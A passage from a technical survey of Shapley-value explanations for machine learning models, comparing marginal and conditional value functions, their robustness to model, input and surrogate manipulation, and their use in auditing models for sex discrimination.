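v(S) = ∫ f(x_S, x_rest) p(x_S, x_rest) dx_rest / p(x_S).

The condition limits how much the product of f and p can change, but computing v(S) also requires dividing by p(x_S). The rarer the known values, the more this division magnifies the change, as in the lighthouse keeper example.

Yeh and colleagues prove the point with two independent standard normal features and the model f₁ = x₁. Their second model adds a constant to f₁ when x₂ takes one extreme value, for example adding 1 when x₂ = 4. The density there is at most about 0.00005, so the change to the model, weighted by density, is tiny. But for an input with x₂ = 4, the value v when only x₂ is known is 0 under f₁ and 1 under the second model.

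The proof also works if the two models differ with nonzero probability. A continuous feature has zero probability of being exactly 4, but the second model could instead add 1 whenever x₂ is at least 4, which affects about one input in 32,000. The weighted change would be no larger, and v would still rise by 1 for each of those inputs.

Yeh and colleagues present this as a correction to Frye and colleagues, who had claimed that conditional values resist off-manifold manipulation. The two results are compatible, because changing a model only on inputs that never occur does not affect exact conditional values, but changing it on rare inputs can greatly change the explanations of those inputs. In the last example, the average change in v over all the data is only about 0.00003.

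Strong T-robustness also has a weakness as a standard, because low density does not always mean little data. Density depends on the units of measurement and usually falls as the number of features grows. With 12 independent standard normal features, it is below 0.00002 even at the centre of the data. If ε is 0.01, the condition would allow the output to change by several hundred for every input. Two models that differ this much would behave completely differently on ordinary data, and a good explanation should reflect that.

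### Another census test

In their experiments, Yeh and colleagues rescaled the density to between 0 and 1. They used census data with 12 features and trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, after adding a small bias related to sex. They compared this network with an altered one whose output rose with the sex feature for realistic inputs but fell with it where the estimated density was low. The two networks made the same prediction for over 99% of people in the test data according to the main text, or over 98% according to an appendix.

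The researchers explained the predictions for 100 people of the same sex and averaged the Shapley values, repeating the experiment with five different splits of the data. The average credit for sex was positive for the original network. For the altered network, it was negative with both marginal sampling and a fixed baseline for the missing features. The credit fell by more than half with conditional sampling, but only slightly with Joint Baseline Shapley, an alternative that Yeh and colleagues had designed to withstand such changes.

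An auditor using conditional values would therefore have been misled less, but she would still have seriously underestimated the influence of sex. Frye and colleagues, by contrast, had found similar conditional values for their two census networks. At least two things could explain the difference.

One is that the altered network also behaved slightly differently on real data. When the two networks predicted the same income class, their probabilities differed by 0.01 on average, and when they predicted different classes, by 0.07. The overall average difference was about 0.01, which allows exact conditional Shapley values to change by up to about 0.02 on average. If sex originally had a credit of 0.03, that credit could fall by more than half within this limit. Yeh and colleagues rescaled each set of Shapley values so that their absolute values added up to 1, so their results do not show how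 much probability the fall represents.

The other is estimation error. To estimate v(S), the researchers drew missing values uniformly from all possible values, then weighted each completed input by its estimated density. Most of these inputs are unrealistic, so the estimate depends heavily on giving them very small weights. The density came from a classifier trained to distinguish real inputs from artificial ones, and the researchers kept its output between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid numerical problems. As a result, even an impossible person counted about one ten-thousandth as much as the most realistic one. If impossible people greatly outnumbered realistic ones in the sample, they could still have influenced the average, and the altered network behaved differently for exactly those people. The paper does not separate this effect from that of the real differences between the networks.

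Estimation is also least reliable for unusual inputs, as another of Yeh and colleagues' examples shows. The model is 10x₁ − 10x₂, and a third feature has no effect on it. All three features are independent and standard normal. For the input (3, −3, 10), the model outputs 60, and the exact conditional values are 30, 30 and 0. But an x₃ of 10 is so extreme that no other data point is close to it. An estimate based on similar data points therefore uses only the input itself, and gives an expected output of 60 when only x₃ is known. If the estimates for the other two features are accurate, the Shapley values become 15, 15 and 30, and the irrelevant feature appears to be the most important.

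In the simulation, the density-weighted estimate still made this mistake with around 1,000 data points and largely corrected it with more than 10,000. Even with 100,000 points, a surrogate that averaged over neighbouring points gave the irrelevant feature more credit than the others. The example uses an extraordinarily rare value, but real records also contain extreme values, sometimes because of typing errors. A conditional explanation of such a record can be misleading even if nobody has altered the model.

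### Small changes to the input

Someone may also alter the input instead of the model. A bank could round an applicant's age or record her occupation under a similar category. If the change hardly affects the prediction, it should hardly affect the explanation either. Marginal values have a stronger guarantee of this than conditional values.

In a marginal calculation, the missing features always come from the same distribution, so a small change to a known value affects v only through the model. In a conditional calculation, the small change also affects which people supply the missing values. Suppose most people retire at 65. If the known age goes from 64 to 65, the calculation fills in the missing features mostly from pensioners instead of workers. The expected output can change sharply, even if the model responds only gradually to age.

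Lin and colleagues measure these effects with three constants:

- L limits how quickly the model's output can change. For any two inputs, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖, where ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between them.
- B is the largest absolute value of the output, as before. It is 1 for a model that outputs a probability.
- M limits how quickly the distribution of the missing features can change. For every coalition, the distance between p(x_rest | x_S) and p(x_rest | x′_S) is at most M‖x_S − x′_S‖. This is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

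Moving the known values by a distance of 1 changes v(S) by at most L with marginal sampling and at most L + 2BM with conditional sampling. The extra term arises because, with conditional sampling, moving the known values also changes the distribution of the missing ones. If that distribution stayed fixed, the average output would change by at most L times the distance. Changing the distribution moves probability from some completed inputs to others, and the amount moved is at most M times the distance. In the worst case, the probability moves from inputs with output −B to inputs with output B, which changes the average by 2B times the amount moved.

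If the features are independent, M is 0 and the two limits are equal. For normally distributed features with variance 1, of which only two are correlated, Lin and colleagues' formula for M becomes

M = ½ √( 2ρ / (1 − ρ²) ),

where ρ is a positive correlation. M is 0.58 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.54 at 0.9, and it grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. For a logistic regression with the weights 5, 0, 3 and 1, L is 1.48. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is therefore 1.48 for marginal sampling and 4.56 for conditional sampling.

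Lin and colleagues also measured how much the explanations changed, because a larger upper limit doesn't prove that conditional explanations change more. They trained a logistic regression on 500 simulated data points with two correlated features, moved 50 test inputs in random directions by distances of up to 2, and recorded the largest change in the Shapley values at each distance. The changes stayed within the upper limits for all three methods, including the one that uses a fixed baseline. The largest changes were greater for conditional values than for the other two, and they grew as the correlation increased.

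The limits were far from tight. When the correlation was 1, the theoretical limit for conditional values was infinite, but the observed changes were modest. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are conservative, partly because L describes the steepest part of the model and most inputs are elsewhere.

In a linear model, an edit can change a conditional explanation without changing the prediction. Suppose the model outputs 5x₁ and ignores x₂, which has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Rozenfeld's formula gives conditional values of 5x₁ − 2.25x₂ for the first feature and 2.25x₂ for the second. Raising x₂ by 1 moves 2.25 of credit from x₁ to x₂, while the prediction and the marginal explanation stay the same. Anyone who can edit a field that the model ignores can influence the conditional explanation this way. An auditor might notice an edit this large, because x₂ has a standard deviation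 of only 0.44 once x₁ is known. A smaller edit would be harder to spot but would move less credit.

Developers can make both kinds of explanation more stable by training a smoother model. Lin and colleagues used weight decay, which penalises large weights during training and so tends to reduce L. They trained networks to predict from 11 chemical measurements whether a white wine had a quality rating above 6. Networks with more weight decay had more stable Shapley values, whether values for the missing features came from a baseline, the marginal distribution or an estimate of the conditional distribution. Test accuracy hardly changed, but on a set of larger photographs, strong weight decay could make the network less accurate. Weight decay does not reduce M, which depends on the data.

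### Tampering with the surrogate or the reference data

All of these limits assume that no one has tampered with the explanation method itself. If the method uses a surrogate model, someone can tamper with that too. In their census test, Yeh and colleagues also altered only the surrogate, not the original network, and the credit assigned to sex again fell by more than half.

The surrogate's squared error, the usual check on its quality, did not reveal the manipulation. It went from 0.0278 to 0.0277 on the validation data and from 0.0136 to 0.0139 on the training data, with a reported uncertainty of 0.001 in each figure.

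Squared error is a poor way to detect manipulation because small shifts in v(S) barely affect it. If someone shifts every output of a perfect surrogate by 0.02, the squared error rises by 0.02², or 0.0004, which is less than the uncertainty in Yeh and colleagues' figures. Yet a shift of 0.02 in the right coalitions could remove most of the credit from a feature whose Shapley value is 0.03.

Yeh and colleagues assume that the user cannot fully control how the surrogate is trained. They argue that tampering would be hard to prove, because developers often have legitimate reasons to add other terms to the training objective. An auditor can avoid this problem by training the surrogate herself on the original model's outputs for real data she has collected. She should not accept the company's surrogate just because its error is low.

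Anyone who supplies the data used to fill in missing features can also distort the explanation by choosing unrepresentative data. The conditional distribution is estimated from these data, and *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) points out that errors in the estimate carry over directly to the Shapley values.

Explanations also vary between randomly drawn reference samples, which makes a biased sample harder to recognise. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, repeatedly drew random reference samples from a set of hospital records and used SHAP to explain deep-learning models. Both the Shapley values and the ranking of the features changed from sample to sample. The changes shrank as the samples grew, and the rankings were more reliable for the most and least important features than for those in between. If a company supplies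 a small reference sample that makes a sensitive feature look moderately unimportant, an auditor may be unable to tell whether this is deliberate or due to chance. Drawing a large sample herself protects against both.

### Diluting the credit

Someone can also weaken a conditional explanation without changing the model, the input or the estimation method. They can add features to the data that carry the same information as the sensitive feature and so share its credit. *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) calls this dilution and shows that adding one perfectly correlated feature can halve a feature's Shapley value.

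For example, on the earlier form that asks for both sex and title, sex had a conditional value of 0.25 for a male applicant. Without the title question, it would have had the whole 0.5. With ten features that reveal sex, including sex itself, each comes first among them in a tenth of the orders and gets 0.05.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses this case for a sensitive feature with a non-sensitive copy. It argues that someone has to decide which features count as players and which are redundant, and that this decision changes the explanation. Unused columns don't affect marginal values, but the company's retraining can still dilute those values if the model then spreads its reliance over several copies.

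Redundant columns often appear for innocent reasons. In Lee and colleagues' example, a loan data set has one column for each applicant's age and another for a stage of life determined by that age. Miroshnikov and colleagues warn that when many features are correlated, their individual Shapley values may become so small that informative features fall to the bottom of the ranking, below less useful features that happen to be independent of the rest.

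Adding the diluted values back together works in the example above, where ten values of 0.05 add up to 0.5, but it can fail when features interact. In the earlier model that approves only young men and older women, sex and age each have a conditional value of 0.25 for an approved applicant, but the expected output stays at 0.5 until both are known.

If we add a title that reveals the applicant's sex, the expected output rises to 1 as soon as age and either sex or title are known. Age completes this combination when it comes second or third, which happens in two thirds of the orders, so its value rises to 0.33. Sex completes it only in the order age, sex, title, one of the six orders, so its value falls to 0.08, and title also gets 0.08. Together, sex and title now have a value of 0.17, compared with 0.25 for sex alone before we added the title.

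A better remedy is to treat the related features as a single player from the start. If sex and title always enter the coalition together, the calculation has only two players again, and each gets 0.25. Miroshnikov and colleagues study this method among other group methods, and show that if the groups are independent, marginal and conditional sampling give them the same values. The groups' marginal values are then as well protected against changes to the model as their conditional values, because splicing whole groups no longer creates unrealistic combinations.

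The auditor still has to find the right groups. A column that matches sex exactly is easy to spot, but several columns together may reveal sex just as well, even if none is strongly correlated with it. Miroshnikov and colleagues group features using a pairwise measure of dependence, which detects non-linear relationships but can miss a feature that is related to sex only in combination with others. An auditor should therefore check whether the credit for a sensitive feature changes much when she adds or removes columns that the model doesn't use.

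## Does a conditional Shapley value describe the model or the data?

Some researchers reject conditional values because a column the model doesn't use can change an explanation. They argue that an explanation of a model should depend on what the model does with its inputs. Others reply that a model's behavior on inputs that never occur hardly matters. The two sides, whose main papers date from 2019 and 2020, disagree about which question a Shapley value should be used to answer.

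### Setting an input or observing it

Janzing and colleagues base their case for marginal values on the difference between setting an input and observing it.

Suppose a bank's program gives applicants 10 points for a high income and 20 points for being over 40. Half of the applicants have high incomes. Of these, 70% are over 40, compared with 30% of the rest. The average score is 15. Among people with high incomes, the average is 24, with 10 points for income and an average of 14 for age. But if someone types a high income into the forms of randomly chosen applicants, those applicants' average score is 20, because their ages stay the same.

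When income enters the coalition first, it therefore adds 9 points in the conditional calculation and 5 in the marginal one. The extra 4 points come from the program's rule about age. Janzing and his co-authors conclude that the conditional calculation credits income with an effect of age. Their argument does not depend on why richer applicants tend to be older.

Frye and colleagues deny that marginal sampling is a controlled experiment, because a neural network may behave wildly on spliced inputs.

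Two of Janzing's co-authors, Blöbaum and Minorics, later accepted much of this objection. In their paper with Taufiq, they point out that even a model with no test error can have misleading marginal values. They still think that setting a feature is the right way to measure its effect, but want to do so only where data occur.

Janzing's argument is sound if the question is how changing an entry on the form would affect the output. It doesn't prove that people want to know this when they ask for an explanation.

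### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion from the axioms. They propose a rule called Dummy, under which a feature gets no credit if changing it never changes the model's output. Shapley's zero-credit rule doesn't guarantee this, because it applies to v rather than to the model.

In their example, a model returns y² and ignores x. In nearly all of the data, x is 1 and y is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. In one very rare row, both x and y are 5, and the output is 25. Either value is enough to identify the rare row, so v rises to 25 as soon as one feature is known. The two features share the difference of 22.5 equally, so x gets 11.25 even though the model ignores it.

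Linearity can fail too. Suppose a second model returns x. If we explain it with x as its only feature, x gets a credit of 4, the difference between 5 and the average of about 1. If we explain the first model with y as its only feature, y gets the full 22.5. But if we add the two models together and explain the sum with both features, each feature gets 13.25. Linearity fails here because each of the separate explanations left out a feature. When all three explanations include both features, the credits add up correctly, as Shapley's theorem requires.

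Sundararajan and Najmi argue that Shapley's theorem is a poor reason for using Shapley values in machine learning, because it leaves the choice of v open. They prefer to fill in missing features from a single chosen baseline, a method that satisfies Dummy. Marginal values also satisfy Dummy, because they average the single-baseline values over many randomly chosen baselines.

They also warn about the consequences for fairness. If a regulator forbids a model from using a feature, a conditional explanation may give that feature a large credit even when the model doesn't use it, making the model appear to break the rule.

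### What the known features reveal

The case for conditional values began with an objection to unrealistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland, who were interested in risk management, objected that marginal sampling evaluates the model at points that never occur and can give highly correlated features implausibly large credit.

Frye and colleagues added a positive argument. They asked what v(S) becomes if the model is as good as possible, so that its output f(x) equals p(y | x), the true probability of the outcome y for people with features x. The conditional value function is then

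v(S) = Σ p(x_rest | x_S) × p(y | x_S, x_rest) = p(y | x_S),

where the sum runs over all possible values of the missing features. The second step is the ordinary rule for averaging a probability over unknown circumstances. Suppose 30% of low-income applicants have steady jobs and repay with probability 0.8, while the other 70% repay with probability 0.5. If only a low income is known, v is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59, which is the actual repayment rate of low-income applicants.

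For an optimal model, a conditional Shapley value measures how much a feature helps to predict the real outcome, and the formula no longer depends on the model. Marginal values don't reduce to such a measure when the features are dependent, because they weight the model's outputs incorrectly.

To test the result, Frye and colleagues returned to their survey of drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD, using ten yes-or-no answers about drugs such as ecstasy and mushrooms. They computed global conditional Shapley values for this forest by exact matching. Then they trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and used each forest's accuracy as the value of its subset. In this second calculation, a feature's Shapley value is the average gain in accuracy from retraining the model with that feature added.

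The two sets of values agreed closely on a bar chart, but the researchers did not report a measure of the agreement. The original forest's marginal values were different.

The conditions suited the theory, because with only ten yes-or-no features a forest can come close to the best possible predictions. The result also partly supports the critics. The retrained forests shared only the data and the training method with the original, so if they give the same values, those values can't depend much on how the original forest combines its inputs. Frye and colleagues accept this, and describe conditional values as measuring a model's dependence on the *information* in each feature.

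Real models are not optimal, however. For any model that outputs a probability,

v(S) = p(y | x_S) + E[ f(X) − p(y | X) | X_S = x_S ].

The last term is the model's average error among people who share the known values. If it is large, conditional values describe the model's mistakes as well as the population.

Suppose men and women each repay 80% of the time, and sex is unrelated to every other feature. A biased model predicts a repayment probability of 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women. Sex carries no information about repayment, so an explanation of the data would give it no credit. Yet its conditional value for a woman is −0.1, because it carries information about the model's *output*. The marginal value is also −0.1. In this case, both values correctly describe the model.

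### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen and colleagues tried to end the dispute by arguing that marginal values are "true to the model", conditional values are "true to the data", and the choice between them depends on the application. They gave an example of each.

The first concerned loans from LendingClub, a website where people lend to one another. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default, and ranked each applicant's features by their marginal and by their conditional Shapley values. They then replaced the top ten features in each ranking with their averages, one at a time from the top down. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. They concluded that marginal values are more useful to a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change.

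But the marginal ranking was bound to win. In a logistic regression, the log odds are a weighted sum of the features, and a feature's marginal value on this scale is its weight times its difference from the average. This is exactly how much the log odds fall when the feature is set to its average, so no ranking can lower the odds faster than one that goes from the largest marginal value to the smallest. The experiment therefore illustrates what marginal values measure, but it doesn't test whether they help applicants. A real applicant can't change her age to the average, and if she pays off a debt, several entries on her form may change at once.

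The second example came from cancer research. Biologists often use a predictive model only to find out which genes affect a tumour's response to a drug. Chen and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia and chose 40 of the genes at random. They simulated a drug response by summing the activity of those 40 and adding some noise. They then trained a linear model with the lasso, a method that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others.

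Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by marginal values. If the lasso picks the wrong gene from a correlated group, a marginal explanation gives the right gene no credit, while a conditional explanation shares the credit across the group. Chen and colleagues conclude that Dummy is not always a desirable rule.

They then replaced the lasso with the elastic net, a similar method that spreads weight across correlated genes. The elastic net's marginal values identified the true genes about as well as the lasso's conditional values had. Computing those conditional values took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the elastic net took a few seconds. A researcher interested in the data can therefore use marginal values, provided that the model spreads weight across correlated features.

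Chen and colleagues are right that marginal and conditional values suit different questions, but their labels, "true to the model" and "true to the data," are misleading. Conditional values are true to the data only if the model is accurate. If a model gives everyone the same output, its conditional values are all zero, even when the features strongly predict the outcome.

Marginal values also depend on the data, not just the model. Take the model x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. Suppose x₁ is 2 for 90% of people and x₂ is 2 for 50%. For someone with both values equal to 2, x₁ gets a credit of 0.1 and x₂ gets 0.5, although the model uses them in the same way. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and his co-authors think it is reasonable, since a value that nearly everyone has does little to explain why a prediction is above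 average.

Marginal and conditional Shapley values are both better described as explaining the model's output. They differ in what it means to know a feature, which is setting an input for marginal values and learning a fact about a person for conditional values.

### What an auditor can conclude

Audits for discrimination don't fit neatly into either of Chen and colleagues' categories. An auditor wants to examine a particular model, which suggests using marginal values. But she also wants to know how the model treats real women and men, including through features that stand in for sex, and marginal values can miss this. Chen and colleagues mention that conditional values could reveal a model's implicit dependence on an excluded feature, but add that simpler methods such as correlation analysis can also find proxies.

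Suppose a haulage company's model approves everyone with a lorry licence (output 1) and rejects everyone else (output 0). Half of the applicants are men, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women have a licence. The model doesn't use sex, so the marginal Shapley value of sex is zero for everyone. The conditional values are different. For a woman with a licence, learning her sex first lowers the expected output from 0.5 to 0.2, and learning it after her licence changes nothing, so the conditional value of her sex is the average of −0.3 and 0, which is −0.15. The conditional value of her licence is 0.65.

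It would be wrong to tell her that the model penalised her for her sex, but the model approves four times as many men as women, so it would also be wrong to conclude from the marginal value that it affects both equally. The licence is a legitimate requirement if the company needs lorry drivers, but it may be a pretext if the job is in an office. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether the requirement is justified.

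The table below sets out what an auditor could infer if she were able to compute the values exactly.

| Result for sex | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero marginal value | Changing the sex entry changes the output for some input | Whether that input could occur in reality |
| Zero marginal value for everyone | Setting the sex entry has no net effect in the calculation | Whether other features stand in for sex |
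| Non-zero conditional value | Sex helps to predict the output | Whether the model uses sex or something related to it |
| Zero conditional global value, measured by squared error | Sex never helps to predict the output, whatever else is known | How the model behaves on inputs that don't occur |

The last row follows from a result in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*. More information never makes the best forecast worse on average, so each contribution is zero or positive. The total is therefore zero only if sex adds nothing to any coalition.

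Even with more data, a conditional value doesn't prove that a model uses a feature. The same paper simulates a model that returns 2x₁ + x₃ and doesn't use x₂, which has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The true conditional importance of x₂ is 1.28, compared with 2.72 for x₁. With 500 rows of data, x₂ was statistically significant in all 60 repetitions under the conditional method and in 5% of them under the marginal method. Both results were correct for the quantities being estimated. But the simulation contradicts the paper's claim elsewhere that its conditional values are valid statements of which features a model uses internally.

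An auditor can learn more from the separate contributions that make up the conditional value. If sex enters first, its contribution for a woman is the average output for women minus the average for everyone. This group comparison needs no Shapley calculation. If sex enters last, its contribution is the change in the expected output from learning sex when every other feature is already known. This change is zero for a model that doesn't use sex, so if it isn't zero, the model must use sex. The Shapley value mixes this evidence of use with the difference between the groups.

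Few applicants share all the other features, so for this test the auditor has to estimate the last contribution from similar applicants, and errors in the estimate could make the model appear to use sex when it doesn't. The test also fails if the other features completely reveal sex. On the form with both sex and title, the last contribution is zero whichever one the model uses. To find out which one it uses, an auditor has to inspect the code or run the model on unrealistic inputs.

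A different approach is to compare whole explanations between groups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that removing a protected attribute from the data doesn't ensure equal treatment, because other features encode that attribute. Equal approval rates don't ensure it either, since a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another so that the effects cancel. He proposes training a second classifier to predict a protected attribute, such as sex, from the Shapley values of the model's predictions. If the classifier does better than chance, he concludes that the model treats the groups differently.

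This can make marginal values useful even when a model relies on a proxy. If the model uses only the title, the marginal value of sex is zero, but that of the title is 0.5 for every man and −0.5 for every woman, so a classifier can identify everyone's sex from these values. It would also guess correctly for 80% of the haulage company's applicants from the marginal value of the licence. Ferrara's definition of equal treatment rules out indirect dependence, so neither model satisfies it. He proposes another test for rankings, which measures whether a protected attribute is still related to the ranking after accounting for the features that someone has decided are relevant to the task.

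### Which value did the software compute?

Recent releases of TreeSHAP use marginal values by default, so an auditor who keeps the default settings will find that sex gets no credit in any model that doesn't use it as an input. She might mistake this for evidence that the model is fair, when it shows only that the company left sex out of the inputs.

Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes Shapley values state which value function they used. They consider interventional values useful for debugging and conditional values useful for measuring predictive importance.

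The two are easily confused, even in their own survey. It describes Frye and colleagues' method as computing "the interventional quantity" on realistic inputs, but the original paper uses the ordinary conditional expectation, and the survey cites that paper earlier when defining conditional values. The description would better fit the hybrid method that Taufiq and colleagues proposed.

The survey also lists four kinds of Shapley value that Sundararajan and Najmi compared, but they studied only three. These fill in the missing features from a conditional distribution, a single baseline or a random baseline.

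### Do the explanations help people decide?

The arguments so far concern what the values mean. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make better decisions after seeing the values. Their 37 participants included professional fraud analysts. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

The participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five data sets on subjects such as credit, maternal health and financial fraud. For each case, they saw the model's score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of Shapley values with short written reasons. The researchers randomly varied the Shapley formulation among eight types and kept the display the same. The participants decided whether each case was risky, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

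No formulation reliably improved accuracy. The estimated odds of a correct decision were 1% lower with conditional explanations than with none, and 24% lower with marginal ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. For conditional explanations, the results are compatible with anything from about 30% lower odds to about 40% higher, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

Conditional explanations raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, while the 11% increase for marginal explanations could have been due to chance. The researchers warn that people may come to rely too much on a model if explanations make them more confident without making them more accurate.

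It is less clear that the *meaning* of conditional values caused the extra confidence. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained a model to output Shapley values in a single step. The feature it ranked as most important matched that of a slower calculation in 80% of cases for marginal values but only 63% for conditional ones. The researchers argue that their approximation was accurate enough to isolate the differences between formulations, but this is hard to accept for conditional values when it got the top feature wrong in more than a third of cases. The participants also judged individual cases and did not look for discrimination, so we can't tell from the experiment which values would help an auditor.

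Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend marginal and conditional values for clarity, but warn about the confidence that conditional values inspire. They include a variant of marginal sampling that draws each missing feature separately, so one artificial applicant may combine values from many people. Only this variant made explanations significantly clearer, raising the odds of a "clear" rating by 52% relative to the average. But it breaks every relationship among the missing features, so the explanations people found clearest came from inputs even less realistic than those of ordinary marginal sampling.

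## Can one explanation ignore unrealistic inputs and still give unused features no credit?

Unrealistic inputs cannot affect conditional Shapley values, and marginal Shapley values give no credit to unused features. An auditor might want an explanation with both properties, but when features depend strongly on one another, no method can have both and still account for the whole prediction.

Suppose two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, are equal for every real person, and each is 1 for half of them. Model f returns x₁ and model g returns x₂. For the input (1, 1), both models output 1, which is 0.5 above their average. They differ only at (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur, so a method that ignores unrealistic inputs must give both models the same explanation. Since f doesn't use x₂ and g doesn't use x₁, both features must get zero credit in that explanation, but the two credits have to add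 up to 0.5.

This argument doesn't rely on Shapley's formula, so it applies to any method that divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. A similar problem arises when the features are only nearly equal. f and g agreed on 98 of the 100 rows in the earlier table. A method that gives unused features nothing must still give x₁ the whole 0.5 under f and nothing under g, so models that almost always agree get opposite explanations.

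Marginal values avoid the contradiction by depending on the outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Conditional values avoid it by giving each feature 0.25 under both models. Knockoffs avoid it by making every credit zero, so the credits no longer add up to the total.

Taufiq and colleagues make part of this argument in an appendix. They take a model f that ignores some feature, and a second model h that equals f for realistic inputs and returns zero for all others. If the feature helps determine whether an input is realistic, h depends on it. They conclude that giving the feature zero credit would be misleading, since f and h are indistinguishable on realistic inputs. They don't derive the contradiction with the total. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) makes a related point in more abstract terms. If we measure the distance between models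 only on real data, two models that agree there count as the same model, and "the" marginal explanation of that model may not be well defined.

The conflict comes from dependence between the features. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that an unused feature gets no conditional credit if it is independent of all the others. An example in *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) shows that a little dependence can change this. The model is x₁ − 2x₂, which does not use the third feature, x₃, and each feature is either 0 or 1. If all eight combinations are equally common, the conditional value of x₃ is zero. If (1, 1, 0) never occurs and the other seven are equally common, x₃ gets about 0.03 at the input (0, 0, 0).

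Mase and colleagues consider it an advantage to be able to credit unused features, though they acknowledge that this is controversial. Their method, Cohort Shapley, averages the model's outputs for real people who resemble the person being explained on the known features, so it never uses an artificial input. They used it to study the role of race in COMPAS risk scores, although the algorithm did not take race as an input and they had only its predictions. *Shapley Sets* (2023) warns, by contrast, that conditional values can lead people to change features that have no effect on the outcome.

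Chen and colleagues advised choosing between marginal and conditional values, but Yeh's and Taufiq's groups each looked for a compromise. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey list three value functions as canonical (marginal, conditional and single-baseline), and neither compromise is among them.

### Joint Baseline Shapley

Yeh and colleagues multiply the model's output for a spliced input by the density of the data there:

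v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest) × p(x_S, x′_rest).

The missing features come from a fixed baseline x′, such as an average applicant. If the combined input is unrealistic, its density p is close to zero, so the model's output hardly affects v(S). Yeh and colleagues call the resulting Shapley values Joint Baseline Shapley. They also propose a random version, which averages v(S) over many baselines.

Unlike conditional values, Joint Baseline Shapley is strongly T-robust. Strong T-robustness considers only model changes that keep f × p nearly the same everywhere. Joint Baseline Shapley's v(S) is f × p at one input, so these changes barely affect it. If the baselines are drawn uniformly from all possible values, the value function of the random version is the conditional one without its division by p(x_S), apart from a constant factor.

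Yeh and colleagues justify the formula with seven axioms:

- Linearity: v is linear in the model f and in the density p.
- Symmetry: if f, p, the input and the baseline treat two features alike, adding either feature to a coalition gives the same v.
- Dummy player: a feature that affects neither f nor p adds nothing to any coalition.
- Null player: when no feature is known, v depends only on f and p at the baseline.
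- Efficiency: v(N) − v(∅) equals f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′).
- Set relevance: v(S) depends only on f and p at inputs that have the known values.
- Strong T-robustness.

They prove that f × p at the spliced input is the only value function that satisfies all seven axioms. The proof takes a coalition S and replaces f and p with versions in which the features in S are set to their known values. By set relevance, this leaves v(S) unchanged. The new functions don't depend on the features in S, so their v(S) equals v(∅) by the dummy player axiom. By the null player axiom, v(∅) depends only on the new functions' values at the baseline, which equal the values of the original f and p at the spliced input. Linearity then makes v(S) a constant times the product of those two values, and efficiency sets the constant to 1.

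According to Yeh and colleagues, the formula is unique up to a constant even without symmetry, efficiency and robustness. That result requires a strong form of linearity, in which doubling the density p doubles v, even though the doubled function is no longer a density. Their appendix states linearity only for mixtures of densities. With this weaker axiom, the single-baseline value function, f(x_S, x′_rest), also satisfies every axiom except efficiency and robustness.

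So the theorem does need at least one of those two axioms, and the efficiency axiom already assumes that the quantity to be divided is f × p. Someone who wants to explain f has no reason to accept that axiom.

The earlier contradiction also applies to Joint Baseline Shapley. When the two features are always equal, (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 0.5 and the mixed inputs have probability 0. With (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the input, v is 0.5 when both features are known and 0 otherwise. Each feature gets 0.25 under both f and g. This doesn't violate the dummy player axiom because x₂ affects the density, even though it doesn't affect f.

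### Estimating the density

To use the formula, an analyst has to estimate p at the spliced inputs. As in their census test, Yeh and colleagues use a classifier trained on equal numbers of real and artificial inputs. If c(x) is the probability it gives to x being real, then an ideal classifier satisfies

p(x) = q(x) × c(x) / (1 − c(x)),

where q is the density of the artificial inputs. If q is the same everywhere, the ratio on the right gives p up to a constant. An input with c = 0.9 is then nine times as dense as one with c = 0.5.

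Yeh and colleagues create the artificial inputs by replacing random features of real data points with baseline values and say that this makes q constant. But values common in the data will also be common among these inputs, so q is at best approximately constant.

Training such a classifier is much faster than training a surrogate model. In an experiment with photographs from 50 categories, the classifier took 74 seconds to train and the surrogate took nearly 50 minutes. Computing the Shapley values took about half an hour per image with either method.

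In that census test, Joint Baseline Shapley's credit for sex hardly fell, and its values varied little across the five repetitions, with a standard deviation below 0.01 for every feature. However, the researchers seem to have used the same density estimate to decide where to alter the network and to compute the explanations. An auditor using a different estimate might treat some of the altered region as realistic, and the test does not measure how that would affect the explanations.

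### Does Joint Baseline Shapley explain the model?

Taufiq and colleagues object that it explains f × p, which can behave quite differently from f. Their example has two independent standard normal features and the model f = exp(x₁²/2), which uses only x₁. The density is

p = exp(−x₁²/2) × exp(−x₂²/2) / 2π,

so x₁ cancels from the product:

f × p = exp(−x₂²/2) / 2π.

All the credit goes to x₂, which the model ignores, and x₁ gets none. Taufiq and colleagues make this point about the random version, but it also holds for any fixed baseline. In their explanations for 500 inputs, the random version ranked x₂ first every time.

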